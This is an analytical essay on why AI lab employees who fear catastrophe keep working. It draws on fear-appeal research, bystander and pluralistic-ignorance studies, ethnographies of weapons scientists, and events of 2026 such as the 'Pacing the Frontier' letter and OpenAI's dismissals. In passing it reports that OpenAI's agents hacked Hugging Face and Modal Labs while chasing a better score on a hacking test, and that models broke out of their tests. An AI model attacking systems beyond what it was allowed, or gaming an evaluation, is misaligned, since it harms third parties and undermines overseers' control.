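Many people at frontier labs could be in the same position as those who look away. They may believe that AI could kill everyone but see no way to help, because the work would go on without them and the company would ignore their objections. Worrying would then only make their days worse. This explanation assumes less self-deception than justification or denial does, since a person can see a danger clearly without knowing how to stop it.

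This explanation is also incomplete, because powerlessness removes a reason to quit without giving anyone a reason to stay. Someone who thinks nothing will help could just as well spend the remaining years with their family. Salary, interest in the work or habit has to explain why people stay.

### Witte's model of threat and efficacy

In 1992, the American communication researcher Kim Witte published the extended parallel process model, a well-known account of why fear appeals sometimes move people to act and sometimes fail. A fear appeal, such as a photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet, is a message meant to change behaviour by presenting a threat.

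In Witte's model, a person who receives such a message first judges how bad the threatened harm would be (severity) and how likely it is to happen to them (susceptibility). If the threat seems small, they ignore the message. If it seems large, they become afraid and then judge whether the recommended action works (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy).

When people see a serious threat and an effective action they can take, they try to reduce the danger, which Witte called danger control. If they see the threat but no such action, they try to reduce their fear instead, which she called fear control. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* describes people in danger control as looking for information or planning to get vaccinated, and people in fear control as avoiding the subject, playing it down or rejecting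 the message.

Defensive avoidance is therefore one form of fear control. If the model is right, frightened researchers will avoid thinking about AI risk when they see no remedy and face it when they see one. This prediction is easier to check than one about a hidden fear of death, because people will usually say whether they think an action would work.

### Scoring efficacy against threat

In 1996 Witte and three colleagues published a short questionnaire to predict which way a person will go. It has several statements about each of the four beliefs, and people rate how far they agree with each statement. The researcher adds up the ratings and subtracts threat from efficacy:

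score = (response efficacy + self-efficacy) − (severity + susceptibility)

A positive score predicts danger control, and a negative score predicts fear control.

Take a simplified version in which people rate one statement for each belief from 1 to 5. An engineer at a frontier lab gives 5 for how bad extinction would be and 3 for how likely it is, so the threat score is 8. The efficacy score depends on which action the engineer has in mind:

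| Action | Would it reduce the danger? | Could the engineer do it? | Efficacy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resign | 1 | 5 | 6 | −2 |
| Get every frontier lab to slow down | 5 | 1 | 6 | −2 |
| Find and report a flaw in a model before release | 4 | 5 | 9 | +1 |

These ratings are invented, but they illustrate how the same person can be both active and avoidant. This engineer would probably work hard on flaws in the model but avoid thinking about the race between companies, and many safety researchers may do the same.

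The table also shows a weakness of the scale, which gives resigning and a general slowdown the same score for opposite reasons. The engineer could easily resign but thinks it would be useless, and thinks a slowdown would work but can't bring one about. Telling the engineer that a slowdown would work is therefore pointless, because the engineer already believes it.

Subtracting threat from efficacy also gives misleading scores at the extremes. Someone who gives the highest ratings to severity and susceptibility has a threat score of 10, which is also the highest possible efficacy score. The scale can therefore never predict that the most frightened people will act, although some of them plainly do. At the other extreme, a person who sees almost no threat (3) and has modest efficacy (5) gets +2, which predicts that they will act. Witte's own model predicts that they would ignore the message,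 so the scale is only useful for people who already take the threat seriously.

### How well frightening messages work

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) is the largest test of these ideas, pooling 127 articles with 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Most of the experiments were about health, including smoking, cancer and HIV. Each compared people who received a more frightening message with people who received a milder one or none, and measured how far their attitudes, intentions or behaviour moved towards what the message recommended.

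| Comparison | Effect (*d*) | 95 percent interval | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fear appeals | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.35 | 248 |
| Message says that the action works or that people can do it | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 92 |
| Message says neither | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 154 |
| Message recommends doing something once | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 | 82 |
| Message recommends doing something repeatedly | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 166 |
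| Very frightening message compared with a moderately frightening one | −0.05 | −0.34 to 0.24 | 21 |

Tannenbaum and her co-authors found that frightening messages that offered no reassurance about the remedy still moved people in the right direction, but only about half as much as messages that did offer it. The data support the weaker of two claims they distinguished, that fear without efficacy persuades people less, but not the stronger claim that it backfires and makes people behave worse.

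There was also no sign that very strong fear drives people away. Beyond a moderate level, more fear made no difference on average. But this result comes from only 21 samples, and the uncertainty interval is wide enough to include a moderate harm or benefit. Terror management theory's predictions about messages that mention death also failed.

Averages can hide particular studies in which a message backfired. Norman Wong and Joseph Cappella's experiment on smokers found almost exactly the pattern Witte would expect, with a *d* of 0.81 when the message included efficacy and −0.01 when it didn't. Each figure comes from more than 270 people. A much smaller study by J. L. Smalec and Renee Klingle, on messages about seeking help for bulimia, found figures of 1.40 and −0.60. But when Sandy Wurtele and James Maddux tried to persuade women to exercise, they found a *d* of 1.42 with no efficacy message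 and 1.22 with a full one. Each of the more extreme figures comes from 40 or fewer people, so chance could explain much of the difference.

Tannenbaum and colleagues note two limits of their analysis. Researchers measured how afraid people felt in only 71 of the 248 samples, so the rest show the effect of frightening messages but not whether fear caused it. Also, the messages that mentioned efficacy and those that didn't mostly came from separate studies, so they may have differed in other ways.

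A more important limit for AI is that the *d* of 0.21 may overstate what fear does to people who see no way out. Even when experimenters give smokers a frightening leaflet that doesn't explain how to quit, the smokers already know that quitting is possible and would help. Someone who learns that AI might kill everyone usually has no such remedy in mind.

### What the critics dispute

Psychologists have argued about fear appeals since at least the 1960s. In *Threatening communication*, Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) thought that earlier reviewers had included too many unsuitable studies. They accepted only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured what people did afterwards. Six qualified, and in those a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high, which is close to what Witte predicted.

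Four years later, Kok, Peters and colleagues (2017) went further, writing that frightening people changes their behaviour only in rare circumstances. When people doubt that they can cope, they react defensively. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* lists seven published comments on their article. In one, *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings increase quitting*, Brewer, Hall and Noar (2018) replied that frightening pictures on cigarette packs do reduce smoking. Brewer had led a trial of more than 2,000 American smokers in which 40 percent of those with pictures on their packs tried to quit within four weeks, compared with 34 percent of those with text warnings.

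Despite the tone of their dispute, both sides think that fear works better when people know what to do. *Sixty years of fear appeal research*, from the critics' side, reviewed six meta-analyses and concluded that information about coping, especially information that raises self-efficacy, does more good than threatening information. The two sides disagree about whether fear does any good without information about coping.

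The critics are right that there is little evidence on behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* found 54 articles, in which fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one article measured whether people got vaccinated, and there the frightening version made no difference. This gap is central to the case of AI developers, because Hubinger and Marks already express strong concern and the puzzle is how they and their colleagues act on it.

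### Doom messages in 63 countries

Climate change is a closer comparison to AI than smoking is, because nobody can remove the danger by changing their own habits. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 kinds of message on 59,440 people in 63 countries. People given the "doom and gloom" message read that the climate was changing faster than scientists had expected and that those who worried about polar bears and rising seas were "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". A control group read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

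The researchers then measured an easy action and a more demanding one. They asked participants whether they would share a social media post about eating less meat and dairy. Later they offered participants a tedious task, searching pages of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for a real tree for each completed page, up to eight.

The doom message raised willingness to share by 12.1 percent compared with the control group, more than any other message, but it reduced the number of trees people planted. It also lowered support for climate policies among people who already doubted climate change.

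This looks like fear without efficacy. Frightened readers spread the alarm, but they may have felt that planting a few trees was pointless against so large a problem. Vlasceanu and her co-authors mention this explanation only as one possibility, and their own results give several reasons to doubt it.

The tree task always came last, and the messages that reduced planting also took the longest to get through, so participants may have run out of time or patience. This can't be the full explanation, because some of the reductions remained when the researchers adjusted for the time spent.

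But two of the other messages that reduced planting don't sound hopeless. One invited people to work together, and the other asked them to write to a child about what they were doing to protect the planet. Another message gave examples of successful collective action, such as the restoration of the ozone layer, to make people feel effective. It did not increase planting, even after the adjustment for time, although five other messages did. If helplessness were the main obstacle, this message should have helped.

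The experiment better supports the more modest conclusion that fear can make people more willing to speak without making them more willing to work. A lab employee who posts warnings on X and returns to training models the next morning would fit that pattern.

### Knowing that an action works

Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, tried to raise efficacy directly. They randomly assigned 7,624 American adults who said they believed in climate change to one of 17 exercises or to a control group. Some exercises taught people how much actions such as driving less would cut emissions. Others calculated participants' carbon footprints.

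These lessons convinced people that the actions would make a difference, but did not make them intend to do more. In the exercise that raised intentions most, people imagined themselves suffering in a future that climate action could have prevented. This made them more afraid and angrier, but did not change their beliefs about the impact of their actions.

This result counts against the view that frightened people only need to hear that a remedy works. It counts less against the idea of self-efficacy, because the two exercises that most increased people's confidence in their own ability also raised their intentions. But these results only concern intentions, and the experiment in 63 countries shows that intentions can be a poor guide to effort.

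The wording of one question may explain part of the puzzle. Sinclair and colleagues asked how much each action would help if many people took it, and people can believe that an action would work for a group without believing that it is worth doing alone. Someone can be certain that the climate would benefit if millions of people stopped flying and still book a flight, because one empty seat changes almost nothing.

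Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested messages about AI in three experiments published in 2025, showing headlines to 10,800 people. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more concerned about catastrophic risks, but no less concerned about the harm AI does today. So on average, readers did not push the frightening idea away. But Hoes and Gilardi were testing whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, not whether frightened readers feel able to act.

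A test of Witte's model would need to vary threat and efficacy separately. *Are Fear Campaigns Effective for Increasing Adherence to COVID-Related Mitigation Measures?* describes a suitable design, in which people read an article about the pandemic that was either more or less threatening and either did or did not boost efficacy. Researchers could adapt this design to an article about AI and also offer readers something that takes effort, such as spending an hour writing letters to politicians, so that the results would not depend on stated intentions.

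### What lab employees asked for in July 2026

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The agents had also hacked into another company, Modal Labs, and were trying to get a better score on a test of their hacking skills. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He later said on a podcast that companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare.

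A week after the disclosure, employees of several frontier labs published *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI companies might be close to automating their own research, and that AI could then improve faster than anyone could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", in case the world needs more time, but they did not ask for a pause. The statement does not specify these tools, which might include ways to check that a rival isn't secretly training a more powerful model.

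A copy of the list of signatures from the first day has 1,134 people, 267 of whom withheld their names. By the next day there were more than 1,200, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 on 2 August. Staff of smaller companies such as Thinking Machines signed as well (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). So did some of the most powerful people in the industry, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

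They wrote that nobody had slowed down yet because each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote more bluntly in a personal comment that the world was in a "deadly race" and that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

### Powerless, or powerless alone

*Pacing the Frontier* says that a slowdown could help if the leading companies and countries carried it out together, but that a company gains little by trying it alone. In Witte's terms, the signers rate a joint slowdown high on response efficacy and low on self-efficacy. This differs from simple powerlessness, in which a person expects nothing to work, whoever tries it. The signers add that the world doesn't yet have the tools to act together, but they treat this as a problem that people can solve.

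The letter describes a race in which each participant is powerless alone. Social scientists call this a collective-action problem, where everyone would be better off if all of them acted, but nobody has enough reason to act alone. Axios calls the companies' position a prisoner's dilemma, which is one version of this problem. Whether the position is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how much the companies fear a catastrophe.

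Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to race or slow down. For company A, winning the race is worth 10 points, losing it costs 10 and a tie is worth nothing. The table subtracts the expected cost of a catastrophe, first for a company that would count it as a loss of 100 points and then for one that would count it as a loss of 1,000:

| What the companies do | Chance of catastrophe | Result for A if catastrophe costs 100 | Result for A if catastrophe costs 1,000 |
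|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 10% | −10 | −100 |
| Only A slows down | 9.5% | −19.5 | −105 |
| Only A races | 9.5% | +0.5 | −85 |
| Both slow down | 4% | −4 | −40 |

If a catastrophe has a payoff of −100, A does better by racing whatever B does. Racing gives A 0.5 instead of −4 if B slows down, and −10 instead of −19.5 if B races. B reasons the same way, so both race and get −10, when they could have had −4 by both slowing down. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Even if the companies agreed to slow down, each would want to break the agreement, so someone would have to enforce it.

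If a catastrophe means a loss of 1,000, A still races when B does, because slowing down alone would leave A slightly worse off. But if B slows down, A wants to slow down too, since −40 is much better than −85. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each company wants to keep an agreement to slow down as long as it is confident that the other will too.

People who sincerely fear extinction should be in an assurance game, where each side prefers to cooperate if the others will, because losing a commercial race matters far less than everyone dying. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, seems to see it this way. He signed the statement because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms", and he wanted the labs to start designing these voluntarily before the government got involved. Designing them would be a waste of time if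 every lab planned to cheat.

OpenAI's own response was more cautious. The company said in a statement, reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, that AI development might "at some point in the future" speed up so much that the world would need to pace it. Mowshowitz argues that companies and governments have to prepare to cooperate well before that point, or they won't be able to when they need to. Cooperation between countries may be harder still. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reports that by September China was calling the idea a "Cold War tactic".

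### How far powerlessness explains the work

Signing the letter was an attempt to reduce the danger, so it counts against the idea that these employees only manage their fear. We can infer little from it about colleagues who did not sign, because people who think nothing can help have no reason to sign. Signing also took little effort, much like sharing a post about the climate, and almost a quarter of those who signed on the first day did so anonymously.

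People described as "powerless" also differ widely in how much power they have. A junior engineer can't slow a company down, but Amodei can, at least for a while. When he signs a statement about competitive pressure, he means that slowing down alone would hurt Anthropic a great deal and achieve little. He may be right, but that is the race argument for staying, and someone who makes it is choosing not to slow down. In July, OpenAI paused training after its agents' attack, which showed that a company can stop on its own for a short time.

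Ordinary employees may also have more power than they feel they have, if they act together. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he came back, and he returned within days.

The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* made no such threat and asked the government for help instead. Some may not want the work to stop, since they asked only for the means to slow it down if necessary. Others might join a walkout if enough colleagues did, but they can't count on that without knowing how worried their colleagues are.

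## When colleagues seem calm: silence and routine in groups

People judge how worried their colleagues are mostly by how they behave, and at work nearly everyone behaves calmly. An engineer who privately fears what the company is building may see people eating lunch and fixing bugs, and conclude that the danger can't be so bad. If those colleagues are reasoning the same way, a whole office can be frightened and still look relaxed. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. The explanation depends more on what members of a group show each other than on any one person's mind.

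### The smoke-filled room

The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published the best-known experiment on this in 1968. They invited male students at Columbia University to discuss life at an urban university and asked them to fill in a questionnaire in a waiting room first. After a few minutes, smoke began coming through a vent in the wall. The researchers watched through a one-way mirror for up to six minutes, by which time the smoke made it hard to see.

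Some students were alone. Others sat with two confederates (people secretly working for the researchers) who glanced at the smoke, shrugged and went on writing. In a third version, all three people in the room were real participants.

| Who was in the room | Number tested | Reported the smoke |
|---|---|---|
| One student alone | 24 students | 18 (75%) |
| One student with two passive confederates | 10 students | 1 (10%) |
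| Three real participants | 8 groups | 3 groups (38%) |

If students in groups of three had reported the smoke as readily as those who were alone, there would have been a 98 percent chance (1 − 0.25³) of at least one report from each group. In five of the eight groups, nobody reported it. These students coughed and rubbed their eyes but stayed in their seats.

Afterwards, those who had stayed in the room said they had decided the smoke wasn't from a fire. They had taken it for steam, air-conditioning vapour or even a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Being in a group therefore seems to have changed how they interpreted the smoke as well as how they responded to it. Almost all of them also said they had paid little attention to the other people in the room. If they were wrong about that, AI developers may also be wrong about whether their colleagues' calm has influenced them,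 so asking them won't provide strong evidence.

FORRT's *Bystander Effect*, a teaching summary of this research, gives two reasons why people in groups are slower to help. They take their cue from others who are doing nothing, and they feel less responsible, as in Bandura's account of shared responsibility. Another of Darley and Latané's experiments isolated the second reason. Students heard someone apparently having a seizure over an intercom, but could not see how anyone else reacted. Before the seizure ended, 85 percent of those who thought nobody else was listening went for help, compared with 31 percent of those who thought four others were listening.

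The smoke experiment had only 10 students in the version with confederates, so the true share who would report the smoke in that situation could be anywhere from almost none to about 45 percent. Even so, chance alone would rarely produce a gap as wide as the one between 75 and 10 percent. That gap is equivalent to a *d* of about 1.8, which is very large. *The Bystander-Effect* (2011), by Peter Fischer, Joachim Krueger and colleagues, pooled studies of more than 7,700 people and found an average effect of about 0.35, with a weaker effect in dangerous emergencies. Other people's presence makes individuals less likely to act, but usually by much less than the smoke experiment suggests.

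### Pluralistic ignorance and fear of punishment

In a 1993 study of pluralistic ignorance, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller asked Princeton students how comfortable they were with drinking on campus and how comfortable the average student was. On an 11-point scale, the students rated their own comfort at about 5.3 on average and the average student's at about 7.0. They must have overestimated each other's comfort, because the average student can't be more comfortable than the students are on average.

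Unfortunately, this mistaken belief can become true, because people may adopt the attitude they wrongly think others hold. According to *Coevolutionary Dynamics of Actions and Opinions in Social Networks* (2022), which models the process mathematically, Prentice and Miller found that by December many of the men had shifted their own attitudes towards the drinking culture they thought everyone else supported. If this happens at AI companies, a new employee who pretends to be calm could actually be calm a few months later.

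Pluralistic ignorance can last for years, but *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) reviews studies in which behaviour changed quickly once researchers told people what others privately thought. In one, Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott worked with married men in Saudi Arabia, most of whom privately supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. When the researchers corrected this mistake, the share who signed their wives up for a job-matching service rose from 23 to 32 percent.

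Fear of punishment also keeps people quiet. An employee may know that the whole team agrees and still say nothing, because the company could fire them. Telling this person what colleagues think won't help much, but legal protection or anonymity might.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that some of them "reasonably fear various forms of retaliation", and asked companies not to punish criticism about risks and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns. The Hill reported that six of the 13 withheld their names. Pluralistic ignorance can't explain this, because the six had already found colleagues who agreed with them.

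If frightened employees keep quiet to protect their jobs, newcomers may mistake their silence for confidence and keep quiet about their own fears. The economist Timur Kuran used this idea to explain why governments that look secure can fall within weeks, once people discover how many others had been hiding their opposition.

### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about advanced AI since the early 2000s, applied the smoke experiment to AI in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He argues that a fire alarm does more than tell people there is a fire. People who ignore smoke coming from under a door will still leave when an alarm rings, even though smoke is better evidence of fire because most alarms are false.

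Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm creates common knowledge. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for walking out. He thinks people who hesitate when they see smoke are worried about panicking in front of others who don't believe there is a fire, even though they attribute their hesitation to their own doubt about whether there is one.

Yudkowsky argued against researchers who wanted to wait for a clear sign that artificial general intelligence was close before they worked on making it safe. He predicted that no such sign would come, because experts often still think an invention is decades away when it is about to arrive. In 1939, for example, the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. Yudkowsky concluded that researchers who wait until it is socially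 safe to be alarmed will wait too long. He borrowed a comparison from Stuart Russell, who said that if astronomers saw an alien spaceship that would land in thirty years, people would start preparing now.

Readers on LessWrong raised some good objections. One pointed out that smoke is public too, and that people respond to alarms partly because schools drill them to do so from childhood. If so, a company could decide in advance which result would make it stop, and practise stopping. Another noted that fire alarms exist because fires are common and easy to recognise, while nobody has seen an AI catastrophe. This is a more serious problem for the analogy, because in the experiment there really was smoke, and the researchers knew that a sensible person would report it. Someone who criticises AI developers for staying calm first has to show that what the developers see is a sign of danger.

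Yudkowsky also admitted that the underlying research might not hold up in the replication crisis, though he expected it to. So far it has held up in a weaker form. In *Would I Be Helped?* (2020), Richard Philpot and colleagues examined security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa, and found that at least one bystander stepped in during about nine out of ten. Somebody was more likely to help when the crowd was larger.

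### Silence about climate change in a Norwegian town

People work at AI companies for years, far longer than the minutes an experiment lasts. The sociologist Kari Norgaard studied a longer silence, about climate change, in *Living in Denial* (2011). She spent the unusually warm winter of 2000–2001 in a rural Norwegian community of about 14,000 people, which she called Bygdaby to protect their privacy. The snow came about two months late, the ski slopes opened with artificial snow, and the lake did not freeze well enough for ice fishing. Newspapers linked the weather to climate change.

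Norgaard interviewed 46 people and followed daily life in the town. Residents knew about climate change, believed in it and mentioned the strange weather. But they hardly discussed it in public, wrote no letters about it to the local paper and put no pressure on politicians.

She attributed the silence to the town's unwritten rules about conversation and emotion. People kept political meetings to local matters they could do something about, and they were expected to keep casual talk light. Teachers felt they should give their pupils hope. Serious talk about climate change made people feel frightened, helpless and guilty, partly because Norway had grown rich from oil, so it broke several of these rules at once. One resident told her that people learned to think one way and live another.

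The residents shared a habit of not bringing up the warm winter. This isn't quite pluralistic ignorance, since they had little reason to think their neighbours were unaware of it. Such a habit can keep people quiet even if they aren't very afraid, and a survey that corrected their beliefs about their neighbours might not end it.

Residents may have had practical reasons for saying little about climate change. A town of 14,000 could not stop it, and people everywhere talk more about their own roads and schools than about global problems. Norgaard's interviews make a purely practical explanation less likely, because residents described the subject as uncomfortable. But she studied only one town, and people tend to describe a silence as awkward when an interviewer asks them about it.

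### How newcomers became weapons scientists

People in Bygdaby avoided the subject of climate change, but scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California designed nuclear weapons all day. Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who had campaigned against nuclear weapons, went to live among the scientists in the late 1980s and described what he learned in *Nuclear Rites* (1996).

The scientists, who included liberals and regular churchgoers, were not cold-hearted or thoughtless about their work. Many told Gusterson that they built the weapons to prevent their use, because an enemy who expected retaliation would not attack. Recruits had often come for interesting physics, good equipment and secure jobs, without having thought hard about nuclear strategy.

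Training then changed the recruits in small steps. They waited months for a security clearance while investigators looked into their private lives. Once cleared, they entered buildings closed to outsiders and learned things they couldn't tell their families. Secrecy drew them closer to their colleagues and kept them from discussing the work with most of the people who might have questioned it.

Nuclear tests had the strongest effect. A team could spend years preparing one, and its members waited anxiously to see whether the device would behave as they had calculated. When it did, they felt they had mastered it. Gusterson saw the tests partly as rituals through which scientists learned, by repetition, that people could control these weapons. Taking part in several successful tests gave a scientist good evidence that the bombs worked as designed, but little evidence about whether deterrence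 would work.

Gusterson rejected the idea, which Lifton popularized, that weapons scientists must have numbed themselves. He thought they had learned how to feel about the bomb from their colleagues, as anti-nuclear activists had learned to feel differently from theirs. A critic who feels dread and assumes everyone else must be suppressing it is treating one group's emotions as the natural ones.

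Something similar could happen at frontier labs. People often join for the interesting problems and learn the company's way of thinking on the job, and their confidence can grow with each model that passes its tests. But many employees became less confident in 2026, when models broke out of their tests and attacked other companies, so group habits evidently did not keep them calm when results were bad.

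### The language of nuclear strategists

Carol Cohn, a feminist scholar, noticed much the same change in herself. In the summer of 1984 she joined 47 other college teachers at a two-week course on nuclear weapons and strategy, then stayed for a year at a university centre for defence studies. She described the experience in *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (1987).

The strategists she met were likeable, and they discussed nuclear war without apparent distress. Much of their vocabulary obscured the victims. "Collateral damage" meant dead civilians, and a "countervalue" attack was an attack on cities. A "clean" bomb released more of its energy as blast and less as radiation.

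Cohn first learned this language so that she could argue with the experts, and was surprised to enjoy it. The terms were quick and clever, and using them made her feel in control. As she joined in more conversations, she became less frightened of nuclear war, but some of her objections also became hard to express. The experts treated her as ignorant when she used plain English and took her seriously when she used their terms. But in those terms she could only discuss what would happen to weapons, and the nearest expression for "peace" was "strategic stability".

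Her account is valuable because she noticed the change in herself, even though she had every reason to resist it. But it can't show that the words caused the change, because anybody who spends a year on a frightening subject may get used to it, whatever vocabulary they use. She was also a single observer describing her own mind.

AI developers use mild terms too. One is "pacing", which means slowing down a race that could kill everyone. The joint letter by the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 credits one of them, Wang, with coining the term. But many insiders also speak with a bluntness that Cohn rarely encountered. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, while still a manager at Anthropic, called building uncontrolled AI "an insane and suicidal thing to do" in a comment she added to *Pacing the Frontier*.

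### The spread of public doubts in September 2026

Coxon's resignation on 8 September was close to a natural test of whether colleagues' silence had kept people from speaking. If many employees had been hiding their fear because they thought they were alone, one public statement should have quickly led others to speak up.

Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) counted nine current and former insiders, including Coxon, who gave public warnings within 72 hours. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, wrote that Coxon's view was "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Alex Turner, who had left DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone. About a week later, CNN reported that dozens of industry colleagues had publicly supported Coxon, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026).

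Zeteo wrote that they seemed to have been holding it in, but some of them, including Coxon, Hubinger and Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, had already spoken up by signing *Pacing the Frontier* in July. The first day's list of signatories included 533 people from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. After that, few employees at either company could have thought they alone were worried.

Some of the comments in July were also openly fearful. David Clyde, who trains models at OpenAI, felt "quite afraid" of every future he could see without a negotiated slowdown. Max Kaufmann of Anthropic was "personally quite scared of the pace of progress". But only 70 signers left a public comment, and not all of these signers were alarmed. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the pace was dangerous yet, and Nate Kratzer of Meta thought good outcomes were most likely. Colleagues could tell from a signature that someone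 wanted the option of slowing down, but they couldn't tell how likely that person thought extinction was.

People's beliefs may have changed less than what they felt able to say in public. In July, Wolfe wrote a measured comment about transparency and international coordination. The day after Coxon's post, he called the pace "frankly terrifying", though he gave no probability of extinction. By then, Hubinger's far more explicit statement had appeared under Coxon's, so a colleague who agreed with it no longer risked looking hysterical.

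Hours before Coxon posted, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wrote that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast. More people might have spoken out in September even without Coxon's post, because models had improved and the summer's hacking incidents were recent.

Coxon's warning was similar to earlier ones that had attracted much less attention. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares it with Jan Leike's May 2024 post resigning from OpenAI, in which he complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike's post had 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million views in two days.

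A model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) shows how similar events can have such different results. Suppose each of 100 employees will speak out once a certain number of others have done so. The first needs nobody else, the second needs one other person, the third needs two, and so on. Once the first speaks, the other 99 follow. But if the second employee needs two others instead of one, the first speaks and nobody follows, although the two groups have almost the same opinions.

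People may therefore have been worried while they were silent, and a later wave of warnings doesn't prove that many of them changed their minds. Lichtenberg adds that such a cascade can make agreement look wider than it is, because people who see many others endorse a claim may copy them instead of using their own judgement. He notes that this can happen as easily with a true warning as with a false one. Because Hubinger spoke early and gave his own estimate, his statement is better evidence than most of the later ones.

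By mid-September the labs had something close to the fire alarm Yudkowsky had thought would never ring. Tens of millions of people had seen Hubinger's post, and an employee could say publicly, without standing out, that AI might kill everyone. Yet most of those who spoke stayed in their jobs, and the companies kept building AI. If embarrassment had been the main thing keeping people at work, we would expect more of them to have left.

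### The dispute over OpenAI's dismissals

At the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had violated its protocols, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The researchers replied about a week later in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, and the two sides have given very different accounts.

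Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the independent evaluator that OpenAI brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He answered that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies to ensure that AI systems could still be monitored, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

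OpenAI called the three fired employees' conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on sensitive information. It denied dismissing them over safety concerns or for speaking out. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the three said they worried that OpenAI might go back on a recent safety commitment, and the company denied abandoning its commitments.

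Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI did not publicly specify what the researchers had shared, and the researchers have an obvious interest in saying they suffered for their principles. Both accounts could also be partly true, since someone working closely with an outside evaluator might break a confidentiality rule while sincerely trying to make AI safer.

The effect on other employees depends less on who is right than on whether they know the rules. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that former colleagues had become "afraid to speak" and could no longer tell which conduct might get them fired. Even an employee who believes OpenAI's version may decide it is safer to say less to outsiders. This silence comes from fear of punishment, but it could later create pluralistic ignorance if new employees mistake their colleagues'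 caution for calm.

The letter also suggests that silence had not been normal at OpenAI. The researchers recalled that until then they could raise safety concerns and disagree openly, and that the company had encouraged them to consult independent experts. They had reason to make OpenAI look bad, so their praise for its earlier culture is believable. The dismissals did not stop all criticism. In November, employees of both OpenAI and Anthropic described their doubts to a reporter, though anonymously.

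### People who discuss the danger and keep working

The smoke-filled room experiment is a poor model for a workplace where people discuss the danger openly. A researcher who had recently left an AI company told CNN that extinction is a common subject at Silicon Valley parties, and that most people in that community would give it some chance of happening. A nervous student in the experiment looked for guidance to people who seemed unconcerned, whereas a nervous newcomer at Anthropic would find that senior staff are nervous too, if Marks is right about them.

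Employees may instead overestimate how frightened everyone is. Safety researchers spend much of their time with other safety researchers, so Anna Wang's "peers" may include few people who sell software or maintain the computers. The dozens who spoke in September were a small part of an industry that employs many thousands. Some teams could still be silent in the way Norgaard described, while others talk about AI risk constantly.

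The false impression of calm may be stronger outside the labs. An anonymous Anthropic employee said in July that politicians and other outsiders often suspect talk of AI's abilities is marketing, while people inside argue about whether AI will advance beyond human control "in two years or four". If executives also soften their language for the press, as Coxon said, the public will base its reaction on people who sound calmer than they are.

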